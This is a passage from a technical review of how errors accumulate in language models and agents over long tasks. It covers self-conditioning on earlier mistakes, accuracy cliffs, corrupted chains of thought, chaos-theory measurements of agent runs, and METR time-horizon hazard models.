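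Thinking models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, did not show the effect. The thinking versions of Qwen3 were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every earlier answer was right. This may be because their training rewards correct answers rather than plausible continuations. It may also be because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn afresh. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

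Deleting old turns also helped a model that didn't use thinking, but this works only because the latest total contains everything the next turn needs. *LEAD* (2026) found that in other long tasks, isolating each step improved reliability more than shortening the context did. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals had mixed results because the rechecking used up context and introduced new mistakes.

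Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a thinking model could do in a single turn and still get the right total at least 80% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make about one error per 10,000 additions and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one per 540.

Newer models have replaced all of these, but scores still fall as chains get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code for 3D worlds in which one event must set off the next. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as much on 13-step chains as on short ones. The drop was smaller when the model ran inside OpenAI's coding tool, Codex CLI. These scores don't show whether the drop comes from harder steps, longer contexts or earlier mistakes.

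### Failed actions in an agent's history

*The Cost of Failure* (2026) tested how earlier mistakes affect agents in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The experimenters inserted invalid actions and the resulting error messages into an agent's history. The agent's success rate was about 6 percentage points lower than with an unaltered history, even though the inserted actions had changed nothing in the game.

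Sinha and colleagues had searched annotated records for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, a pattern that resembles self-conditioning. They estimated that 48% of failures on ALFWorld fit this pattern, as did 33% on a shopping benchmark and 20% on a benchmark for general assistants. But an agent can also repeat a mistake because it doesn't know a better way, so the insertion experiment is better evidence that the history itself harms performance.

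Models can also repeat their own mistakes. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) gave small coding models their own failed programs to repair. The models often wrote nearly the same program again, and did better when they started afresh without seeing the failure. Having them first explain what went wrong reduced the copying, but the smallest model still scored 6.1 points lower this way than when it started afresh.

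### Errors that stay in the state

Self-conditioning concerns new errors, but an old error may also persist in the state even if the model makes no more mistakes. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) separates the two in a 64-step run in which each step could depend on earlier results. The model failed to supply a needed value at 19 steps, and another 26 steps were wrong only because they used an earlier wrong result. Counting every wrong step as a new error would therefore have more than doubled the estimated one-step error rate.

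*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) directly measured whether an error persists. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed a 400-step ledger and included a count of the records so far in each line of its output. In 20 runs, the model never got this count wrong. Serval then changed one count in the model's history to 10 more than the true value. The model kept counting up from the wrong number, and 20 steps later it was still off by 10 in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the correct count preceded each later message, the model returned to the true value within two steps every time.

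In the earlier recurrence, the amplification factor for this error was 1 without the reminder and close to 0 with it. The model had copied the count reliably but had never checked it against the number of records. Because Serval repeated the reminder at every step, the experiment doesn't show whether one reminder would have been enough.

The ledger task also shows that an error rate can rise because the task gets harder, which can be mistaken for the model getting worse. The model had to flag any record it had seen before, and its chance of a first error in this part of the task rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second. Part of the rise came from repeats 150 or 300 steps apart, which were rare or impossible in the first half. For repeats 5 or 40 steps apart, the model did no worse late in the run. The rest of the rise came from false alarms, which became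 more common as the list of old records grew.

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026), the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had to compute MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a text, through 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, while the model carried four large numbers from one call to the next. MD5 scrambles its input so thoroughly that a single wrong digit, if uncorrected, changes the whole result. Of the 34 runs that produced an answer, 21 got it right, which corresponds to an error rate of about 0.25% per call. Another 71 runs, some of them aborted during development, produced no answer.

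Success collapsed when the software stopped including the model's reasoning from earlier turns in its input, but deleting old turns had helped in the running-sum task. A model's history contains both its mistakes and the information it needs to continue, so deleting text can remove either.

### Accuracy cliffs

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, found that accuracy falls faster than exponentially as a task gets longer. The fall would be exponential if every step had the same independent chance of error. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without tools on three repetitive tasks: replacing each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, adding long numbers, and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. An answer counted as right only if every position in it was right.

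Accuracy stayed high on short problems and then collapsed around a characteristic length, which ranged from 7 to 344 positions depending on the model and task. The exponential law failed on all 19 curves that Hou and colleagues fitted. In its place they use

P(correct) = exp(−β₀·N·α^(N−1))

where N is the length, β₀ is the basic error rate and α describes how much the error rate rises with length. The fitted values of α lie between 1.003 and 1.10. For example, with β₀ = 0.001 and α = 1.03, accuracy is 81% at length 50, 15% at length 100 and almost zero at length 150. With α = 1, it would still be 86% at length 150. Other formulas fit about as well, and one of them fits most of the curves better, so the data establish the cliff but not its exact shape.

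α looks like an amplification factor but measures something else. In the letter task, a wrong letter doesn't change the correct answer for the next one, so there is no accumulated error to amplify. Self-conditioning on wrong answers can't explain the cliff either. The chance of a flawless answer depends only on the hazard rate, the chance of a first error given none so far, and before the first error the answer contains no mistake to imitate. The hazard rate itself must therefore be higher in longer problems. Mistakes in the reasoning that some models write before they answer could contribute to this, but Hou and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

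*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) also finds the constant-rate formula too optimistic and attributes this to the damage that follows a first error. But the formula already counts a run as failed at its first error, so later damage can't lower the predicted success rate any further.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, propose a gentler rise, in which each step adds about 0.1 percentage points to the error rate. Over 30 steps, this rise alone would reduce the chance of a flawless run to about 63% of what it would be at a constant error rate. Guo and colleagues inferred the error rates from overall accuracy rather than measuring them step by step. The twelve models they tested fell to 50% accuracy on puzzles that needed between 19 and 31 moves, but the models had to find the moves themselves, so longer puzzles also required more planning. With tools, the models'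 accuracy on one set of puzzles was 76% to 94%, compared with 17% to 42% for written reasoning alone.

The error rate does not rise in every task. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) examined long additions with exactly 15 places where a carry was easy to get wrong. For some models, the results matched a formula with the same independent chance of error at each of these places.

### Do a few decisive tokens matter most?

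The addition result resembles the argument by Arbuzov and colleagues that reliability depends on a few key tokens. In their two-rate formula, the additions would have 15 key tokens and almost no errors on the other tokens.

Arbuzov and colleagues took their evidence from other people's experiments. In one, a model's prediction error on the 9% of tokens that depend on distant context had a correlation of −0.96 with its performance on other tasks, while its error on the remaining 91% was almost unrelated to performance. In others, changing a carefully chosen 5% to 10% of the tokens in a text was enough to change a model's decision. Taking a majority vote over several attempts raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 points, which suggests that different attempts go wrong in different places.

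These results show that some tokens matter much more than others, but not that key tokens become rarer as a text gets longer, which the optimistic conclusion requires. Arbuzov and colleagues expect the share of key tokens to be stable. If it stayed at 9%, with a 1% error rate at each key token and no errors elsewhere, a 1,000-token answer would be right 40% of the time and a 10,000-token answer about 0.01% of the time. Accuracy would still decay exponentially, only more slowly than if every token mattered. The tasks with accuracy cliffs don't test the argument, because Hou and colleagues designed them so that every position matters.

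### Corrupting a chain of thought

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. An experimenter can stop the model partway, change what it has written and let it continue. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) did this with nine open-weight reasoning models in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They used problems in mathematics, science and logic that all nine had already solved. They interrupted each chain at five points, made one of seven changes and sampled eight continuations. They counted a model as having recovered if at least five of the eight reached the right answer.

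Most models almost always recovered. In one test with changes 30% of the way through, QwQ-32B, the strongest of three models, recovered 99% of the time, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered 65% of the time. These rates barely changed when the models took over each other's corrupted reasoning, with QwQ-32B recovering 97% of the time and the small model 67%. Recovery therefore depended much more on the model that continued the reasoning than on the one that had started it.

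The models often recovered by expressing doubt, with phrases such as "Wait" or "let me check". Doubt rose immediately after most changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing the earlier reasoning removed many of these phrases without changing its content, and this reduced accuracy more consistently than inserting false statements did. Adding the word "Wait" after a change usually helped a little. It helped most when the inserted text was the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic, raising recovery on the logic problems by 7 to 21 percentage points.

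Recovery also requires extra text, which takes time and money to generate. The table shows how much longer or shorter the reasoning became, not counting the inserted text.

| Change to the reasoning | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step from another model | +14% | +1% | +8% |
| Paraphrase of everything so far | −37% | −62% | −44% |
| Random characters | +111% | +6% | +6% |
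| Unrelated Wikipedia text | +665% | +54% | +167% |
| Wrong step | +32% | +10% | +16% |
| False mathematical fact | +66% | +15% | +18% |
| Start of unrelated reasoning | +146% | +22% | +35% |

Inserting a wrong step usually lengthened the output far less than inserting a paragraph of irrelevant text. One model, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote about five times as much even when the inserted step was correct, so error correction doesn't explain all the extra text.

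In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested 13 models, including larger commercial ones, on school mathematics. They gave each model the beginning of a solution, either correct or with one false calculation. The false calculation reduced accuracy from 80% to 22% for Ministral 3B and from 99% to 92% for GPT 5.2. It made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash. Each figure comes from 100 problems, so differences of a few points could be chance.

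In one of their examples, a boy has 56 buttons and gives half away, but the corrupted solution changes the 56 to 54. GPT 4o-mini used the wrong number and answered 27 instead of 28. The error shrank from 2 to 1, an amplification factor of 0.5, but the answer was still wrong, because shrinking an error in an exact calculation doesn't help unless the error disappears completely.

The placement of a corruption can also distort the results. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) took a small model's own correct reasoning and added a line stating a wrong final answer. The model followed the wrong answer 69% of the time. An experiment that corrupts the stated answer may therefore mostly measure how readily a model copies that answer, rather than how errors spread through the reasoning. The wrong steps in the two studies above came earlier, so this problem affects them less.

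Training may improve recovery. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model on competition problems, some of which came with a flawed first step. On test problems with a flawed first step, it solved 24%, compared with 19% for a model trained without flawed steps and 20% for the untrained model. Both trained models solved 41% of ordinary problems. With only 100 test problems, a gap of five points is weak evidence. Like DAgger, the method trains on states that follow a mistake, but here another model made the mistakes, which may differ from the trained model's own.

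### Amplification and damping

These experiments measure two kinds of feedback. The first is how long an existing error lasts. Serval's wrong count lasted indefinitely without a reminder, while strong reasoning models removed most false statements within a few sentences. The second is how much existing errors raise the rate of new ones, which the experiments with edited histories measure.

The second kind needn't lead to runaway failure. Suppose the error rate is e₀ when the history is clean and e₀ + s·x when a share x of the earlier answers are wrong. If s is below 1, the share of wrong answers settles where x = e₀ + s·x, so

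x = e₀/(1 − s)

With e₀ at 2%, the share settles at 4% if s is 0.5 and at 20% if s is 0.9. If s is 1 or more, errors become more common until almost every answer is wrong or the straight-line relationship no longer holds. For the thinking versions of Qwen3, s was about zero. But turn accuracy measures only the update, so this doesn't mean those models corrected their wrong totals.

These estimates may not apply to errors that models make on their own. An inserted error often stands out because another model wrote it, and in one example a reasoning model wrote "Wait" even after a correct insertion. When a model makes its own mistake, the fault that caused it is usually still present. A model that wrongly treats a function as sorting a list in ascending order will probably approve its own code when it checks it. Von Recum and colleagues also used problems that the models could already solve,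 so recovery is likely to be less common on harder problems. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents made their own mistakes in simple artificial environments. Those that chose one step at a time rarely recovered from an early error, while those that compared the later consequences of each option recovered consistently.

Nearly all the corrupted steps were also only text. A reasoning model can ignore a false sentence once it detects the error, but an agent that has already acted on the sentence, perhaps by overwriting a file or sending an invoice, also has to find and undo the consequences.

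## Measuring agent runs as dynamical systems

Serval could find the amplification factor of a wrong count because a count is a number, so its error is easy to measure. Most of an agent's state has no numerical scale. Several research groups have nevertheless applied the tools of chaos theory to whole runs of language models, and some report finding chaos. Checking such a claim requires a state, a distance between states, a small perturbation and a second run for comparison, all of which are hard to define for text.

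### What a measurement needs

When a model is writing text, its state is its whole context, which gets longer with every token. Such a system never returns to an earlier state, as Farid (2026) points out in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, a review of about 200 papers. A model "stuck in a loop" is therefore one whose recent tokens repeat. The text of an agent's run may also leave out changes to files and databases.

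To measure the distance between texts, most studies convert each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Embeddings are good at detecting a change of topic but can miss an error. "Pay Ms Ito €500" and "Pay Ms Ito €5,000" would probably have nearly identical embeddings, although one may be an expensive mistake. "Five hundred euros are due to Ms Ito" would probably be further from the first sentence, although it refers to the same payment. Jaca, Török and Benedek acknowledge in *Chaos in reason* (2026) that no standard distance exists for such spaces, so they use several.

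Even a one-character edit can be a large perturbation, so some researchers instead make much smaller changes to the numbers inside a model. However, those changes may not resemble anything that happens in normal use.

The comparison run should differ from the original only by the perturbation. This is hard with commercial models, which often answer the same prompt differently even at temperature 0, where a model should always pick its top-ranked token. Researchers can instead run an open-weight model on their own hardware and fix every source of randomness, so that repeated runs match exactly.

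### Rounding errors and close calls

*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) tracks how tiny nudges to the input numbers of two open-weight models affect the models' layers. Most nudges rounded away and had no effect. Near 0.01, standard 32-bit numbers are about a billionth apart, so a much smaller nudge usually disappears. Occasionally a nudge crossed a rounding boundary and the model's output jumped. The median rate of change was zero in every test, while the mean ranged from about 260,000 to 8.8 million. Much larger nudges outweighed the rounding.

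The huge averages come from dividing a small jump by a far smaller nudge. In three of the four tests, the top-ranked token's smallest lead over the runner-up matched its average lead to four decimal places, so the rounding errors would not have changed the model's choice.

Rounding can change which token a model picks when the top two have nearly equal scores. Islam and colleagues adjusted the input for "The capital of France is" until the top two tokens almost tied, then tried a grid of further changes no larger than 10^−8 in each direction. The top token differed in about 16% of pairs of neighbouring grid points.

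Jaca and colleagues slightly changed the numbers that represent the prompt in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, then tracked the resulting differences through entire answers. At first, the original and altered runs chose the same tokens, and the difference inside the model sometimes shrank. Then one token differed and the runs separated quickly. About 90% of the pairs followed this pattern. A Lyapunov exponent assumes exponential growth, but exponential curves generally fitted the data poorly, so the researchers also counted the number of tokens before the first mismatch.

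Choosing a token works much like rounding. A small difference either leaves the text unchanged or produces a different word. The Lorenz equations have no such threshold, and even the smallest gap between two trajectories grows on average.

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, tested whether runs split mainly where the top two candidate tokens have similar scores. They pushed the internal state of a 7-billion-parameter model at selected tokens. Where the scores were close, 11.8% of the pushes changed the text within the next ten tokens. Where the top token was far ahead, none of 2,560 pushes did, even when the push was as large as the state itself. Pushes that narrowed the top token's lead changed the text 43% of the time, compared with 2.5% for pushes that widened it.

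A change in wording may not affect what agents prefer or decide. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai continued 15 of the altered texts to the end of a five-agent discussion. All 15 discussions still differed in wording, but only four also differed in the agents' preferences or decision, and three of those four ended in a different final decision. So the tokens that are easiest to change may not be the key tokens in Arbuzov and colleagues' argument.

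### Committees that change their decision

The five-agent discussion comes from an earlier experiment by Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*. Five agents debate a policy question for 20 rounds and choose one of three options. In each round, every agent states how strongly it favours each option, and the averages across the five agents form a state of three numbers. The distance between any two states is easy to define, but the state leaves out everything else in the debate.

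When Shimao and colleagues ran the committee on their own hardware, exact reruns were identical. They then compared 20 versions of each scenario that differed only in wording or formatting. The debates diverged over the rounds in nearly all of the 12 scenarios, and the final recommendation often changed. Agents that each gave one independent judgement were often less sensitive to the wording. Debate therefore seems to amplify differences already present at the start.

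Shimao and colleagues also tested commercial models, which produced different debates from identical prompts even at temperature 0. To measure how fast the debates diverged, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the average distance between debates from round 3 to round 20. The table gives the results for a health-care scenario.

| Committee | Growth rate per round | Implied growth over 17 rounds |
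|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.022 | 1.5-fold |
| One model, assigned roles | 0.054 | 2.5-fold |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.095 | 5-fold |
| Mixed models, assigned roles | 0.052 | 2.4-fold |

Even fivefold growth over 17 rounds is weak evidence of an exponential, since a distance that rises at a constant rate could also grow fivefold in that time. Averaging could hide sudden jumps. If each pair of debates stayed almost identical until it split at a random time, the average distance over many pairs would still rise smoothly. Shimao and colleagues describe their rates as indices of instability and don't claim to have proved chaos.

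Letting the agents see only the last 3 arguments instead of the last 15 reduced the growth rate in all four scenarios tested. This suggests that differences grow partly because the agents keep reusing earlier arguments.

*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports a more stable pattern, in which debates settle within the range of the agents' underlying beliefs. The two findings are compatible, because a small change in wording could still move the outcome within that range.

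### Repeating the same prompt

Some agents repeatedly revise their own work. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, studied a simple case in which an 8-billion-parameter model rewrote one sentence 50 times. When the prompt asked for slightly more natural wording with the same meaning, each version stayed close to the previous one, with similarity between 0.82 and 0.95, where 1 means identical. Similarity to the original settled near 0.75. When the prompt instead asked the model to summarise the sentence and negate its main idea, similarity between successive versions mostly varied between 0.2 and 0.6, and the text never settled.

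Tacheny calls the first loop contractive and the second exploratory, but a single run that settles can't show that nearby runs move closer together. Two rewriting loops, one started from a sentence about music and the other from a sentence about tax law, could both settle without getting closer to each other. The second loop doesn't show that small differences grow, because its prompt required a large change at every step and the temperature of 0.8 added randomness. Tacheny notes that the classical stability theorems need conditions that nobody can verify for a prompt acting on text.

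*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) had several models paraphrase varied texts for 15 rounds. The models tended to cycle through a few versions of each text instead of settling on one. Alternating between prompts or models disrupted the cycles only slightly. Tacheny saw no cycles, so the pattern may depend on the model, the prompt or the settings.

Repetition loops within a single text allow more exact mathematics. Farid shows that when a model is repeating itself, its chance of leaving the loop at a given step is approximately

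P(leave) ≈ m·e^(−Δ/T)

where T is a low temperature, Δ is the gap in score between the repeating token and its closest rival, and m is the number of rivals with that score. With one rival and a gap of 5, the chance is about 0.7% at temperature 1 and 0.005% at temperature 0.5. Farid measured these gaps in GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of small models. The gap grew as the loop repeated and then levelled off, so a loop became harder to leave but never impossible.

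### Comparing an agent's state with the truth

Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, compare facts instead of embeddings. From the record of a run, they work out the state that the agent's words and actions imply. They then work out the true state separately, from sources such as a simulator, a database or an answer key. Each state has up to seven components: progress, beliefs about the environment, broken rules, unresolved uncertainty, tool errors, memory and the current plan. The error is

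e = √(w₁d₁² + w₂d₂² + …)

where d is the scaled difference in a component and w is its weight, with weights that add up to 1. An agent that gets one of four equally weighted components completely wrong and the others right has an error of 0.5. This distance is closer to what matters in a task than the similarity of two texts, but it depends on the weights. A wrong customer number could count the same as a poor guess about the next step.

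Song and Cai ran their tests in seven environments: a puzzle with adjustable difficulty, customer service for a shop, customer service for an airline, research questions for a general assistant, household chores in ALFWorld, questions that require several documents, and Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off by simple rules. Most tests used only one or two environments. Of the 22 combinations of test and environment, they rate 13 as supporting their account. They rate the other nine as partial, better explained in another way, or showing the limits of an effect or of a model's abilities.

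Agents can continue to take valid actions after losing track of the task. Song and Cai score each action 1 if it is valid and 0 if not, then subtract the accuracy of the agent's state, which is 1 − e. On the research questions, this gap averaged 0.857 at steps where the agent drew an intermediate conclusion, so at least 85.7% of those actions were valid, while the state was at most 14.3% accurate on average. On the airline tasks, the gap was 0.62 to 0.68. The agent in the wrong folder had the same problem, since writing each page was a valid action. In an earlier paper, *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026), Song and Cai also found that the state usually went wrong before the agent took an invalid action.

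Errors also tended to come in bursts. In the shop tasks, a simulation with the same average error rate but independent errors produced fewer long bursts than the agents did. A two-state Markov chain, like the on-track and off-track chain, matched the bursts better.

Song and Cai found that wrong beliefs didn't trap an agent in ALFWorld. The agent left a wrong state with probability 0.97, but it also left a successful one with probability 0.82. If these were constant chances per step, an agent would be in the successful state only about 54% of the time, so fast recovery doesn't make an agent reliable if it loses the correct state almost as fast.

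Song and Cai made the puzzle agent collapse by injecting stress. The amount of stress predicted collapse with a score of 0.979, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0.5 is guessing. Stress that arose naturally in the shop tasks predicted later failures with a score of only 0.616, and task difficulty predicted them about as well. No single remedy worked best everywhere. ALFWorld agents did better with more exploration or memory, while shop agents did best with stronger verification or no intervention.

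### Do the results show criticality or weak chaos?

Song and Cai interpret some of these results as self-organised criticality, in which a system moves to the edge of collapse by itself. The standard example is a sandpile. As grains fall on it one at a time, the pile gets steeper until the next grain can start an avalanche of almost any size. The sizes follow a power law, so each tenfold increase in size makes avalanches rarer by the same factor.

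The stress experiment doesn't show this, because Song and Cai raised the stress themselves. They define an avalanche of errors as a stretch of steps with an error above a threshold. In the shop tasks, a power law with a cut-off and a lognormal distribution both fitted the avalanche sizes better than a pure power law, and a lognormal distribution can arise without criticality. The largest avalanche in the puzzle grew from 7 to 490 as runs got longer, but this could happen in any system with uncorrected errors, because those errors last until the end of the run. Song and Cai conclude that the evidence doesn't support a universal or sharply defined critical regime.

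Similar caution applies to the "phase transition" in their earlier paper, where agents went from reliable success to collapse as the state grew and its parts became more interdependent. In physics, a phase transition is perfectly sharp only in the limit of an infinitely large system, and the paper makes no claim about that limit. A steep fall over a finite range also resembles the accuracy cliffs that Hou and colleagues found, which a rising error rate can explain.

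Weak chaos usually means that gaps between trajectories grow as a power of time, more slowly than an exponential. Song and Cai compared pairs of runs on versions of the puzzle in which each step relied on longer chains of earlier results, a property they call dependency depth. They fitted both a power law and an exponential, and compared the fits using a standard score called AIC. Statisticians usually treat an AIC difference below 2 as too small to favour either curve.

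| Dependency depth | Pairs that a power law fits better | Average AIC advantage of the power law | Steps until the gap stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | −2.8 | 11.9 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.6 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 70% | 0.6 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 67% | 0.1 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 70% | 0.5 | 10.3 |

At depths of 2 or more, the power law fits slightly better than an exponential, but not by enough to rule the exponential out, and the gap between runs stops growing after about 7 to 11 steps. The exponential has a clearer advantage at depth 1, but the runs barely diverged there, with an average gap of 0.12 compared with about 1.9 at greater depths.

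The limit on the gap isn't evidence of chaos either, because a puzzle with a finite number of facts limits the gap whether errors multiply, add up steadily or all appear at once. The results do show that errors spread further when steps depend on one another, which is useful to know and can happen without chaos.

### Claimed limits on long reasoning

Two papers from 2026 argue that reasoning must fail beyond a certain length. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, assume that a small error δ in the model's state changes according to

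δ(t+1) ≈ A·δ(t) + noise

where A is a matrix. Its spectral radius ρ is the factor by which repeated multiplication by A eventually makes errors grow or shrink per step. Starting from no error, the variance after N steps is about σ²(1 + ρ² + ρ⁴ + … + ρ^(2(N−1))), where σ² is the variance of the noise from one step. Li and colleagues say that reasoning fails when this total exceeds a tolerance.

This is the earlier recurrence for error size, but with random errors. If the tolerance is 100σ², reasoning lasts about 16 steps when ρ = 1.1, about 55 when ρ = 1.01 and 100 when ρ = 1. When ρ = 0.9, the variance never exceeds about 5.3σ², so there is no limit on the number of steps. The strict limit therefore depends on the assumption that ρ is greater than 1, which Li and colleagues call typical of complex tasks but don't measure. The model also assumes that no outside feedback removes errors and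 that a small change in the state has a small effect on the next state, but Jaca and colleagues saw sudden jumps when a token changed.

Li and colleagues estimate the growth rate from how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier text, rather than measuring it directly. Their method, Halo, adds up these estimates and replaces the reasoning so far with a summary when the total gets too high. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, Halo raised the success rate of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 12.5% to 42.7%. But CoT-Valve, a method that shortens reasoning, reached 40.2% and used less text. In another comparison in the paper, a closely related Llama model scored 76.8% on the same benchmark without Halo, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. Success also fell below 10% for reasoning longer than about 20 steps, but this may be partly because harder problems tend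 to need longer reasoning. These tests all measure accuracy and don't establish that errors grow exponentially.

The other argument, in Liao's (2026) *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, makes nearly the opposite assumption, that each step brings any two distributions of states closer together by multiplying their total-variation distance by at most η < 1. States that lead to the right answer then become harder to distinguish from states that lead to the wrong one. After t steps, the model's advantage over guessing is at most η^t times its initial value. With η = 0.99 and a perfect start, the advantage falls below 10% within about 230 steps.

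Li and colleagues attribute reasoning failures to growing errors, while Liao attributes them to fading information. Contraction helps if it removes errors but preserves the facts the task depends on. But under Liao's assumption, all differences fade, including those between tasks.

The assumption that η is below 1 fails for a language model that can still read its full context, if the state includes that context. Each step only adds text, so two runs that start from different prompts still have different contexts after 1,000 steps, and the total-variation distance between their distributions stays at 1. The model may fail to use the earlier information even though the context still contains it. The assumption becomes more plausible once old text drops out of the context. Liao acknowledges that the paper doesn't derive η from how language models work. The analysis also excludes resets and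 outside information that could remove the accumulated uncertainty.

Liao's experiments don't measure η in a language model either. One simulates a walker that sometimes steps backwards along a line. In another, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o explored rooms in a text game. Splitting the run into segments and removing repeated moves helped them visit more rooms. But the experiment reused a model's earlier answer whenever the model faced the same room and available actions. That rule could trap an agent in a loop even if the model had lost no information. The experiment therefore supports preventing loops, but it doesn't test the theorem.

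At most, the two arguments apply to how long a model can reason without running tests, reading files or correcting its work, and only if their assumptions hold. Neither sets a limit for an agent that does these things.

### Measured quantities and metaphors

Farid labels each proposed link between language models and dynamical systems as proved, measured or conjectured, and lists the Lyapunov exponent of text generation as not yet measured. The fits by Jaca and colleagues don't provide that measurement, because the growth was mostly not exponential. Farid also cites work on a modified generation process that feeds back a weighted average of the possible next tokens instead of choosing one. That process can be chaotic, with positive exponents over finite times, but it lacks the discrete choice that causes jumps in ordinary models.

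Researchers have measured how long two runs keep choosing the same tokens, how fast committees' preferences diverge, how likely a model is to leave a repetition loop, and, in particular benchmarks, how far an agent's implied state is from the truth. "Critical point" and "weak chaos" are still metaphors when applied to agents. So is "attractor" when the only evidence is that one run of a prompt loop settled. The limits on reasoning length follow from assumptions that nobody has verified for language models.

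An experimenter can measure an amplification factor for a single quantity with a natural scale, such as Serval's count. For a whole coding agent, an experimenter could restart a run many times from the same point, as Shen and colleagues did, then do the same with a copy that has one fact changed in its files. Comparing how often the two versions succeed would show how much that mistake matters and how its effect depends on the time left to repair it. This would not give a single amplification factor for the agent, because other mistakes could have completely different effects.

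## What success rates on longer tasks reveal

Much of the data on agents and long tasks records only whether each run succeeded. If the tasks vary in length, these results show how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Several researchers have tried to infer from that decline whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. This is difficult because long tasks may differ from short ones in more than length.

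### Time horizons

The best-known measurements come from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an agent completes half the time. METR pays experts to attempt the same tasks as the agents and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to each agent's results:

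P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

In March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons were doubling every seven months. METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR later warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had tested public models on newer, harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and found horizons of up to 27 hours. They estimated that horizons were doubling about every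 3.6 months.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. If all of METR's human task times were off by the typical difference between two people, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

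An extra hour of human time also doesn't always make a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For the same reason, an agent's chance of failing per human-minute will appear to drop in that range, whatever is happening during its runs.

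### A constant chance of failing

The simplest explanation for the decline is that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this model and found that it fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. The success rate is then

P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

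so the 50% horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. This is LeCun's formula with human minutes in place of tokens. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The constant-hazard model also predicts horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the original data, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough given the noise. Human success rates fell more slowly than predicted. People completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard would give a success rate of about 0.4% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was still above 20%.

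Ord took the good fit for AI as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. But an agent that recovers well can also have a constant hazard. In Wang and colleagues' chain with permanent failure, an agent with a recovery probability of 0.25 recovers from five out of six mistakes. Its hazard still settles at a constant 0.46% per step, because it keeps making new mistakes and occasionally one causes permanent failure.

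### The case for a falling hazard

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted a slightly more flexible model to METR's data, the Weibull distribution:

P(success) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

The hazard stays constant during a task if the shape k is 1, rises if k is above 1, and falls if k is below 1. For example, with k = 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter every time the elapsed task time doubles.

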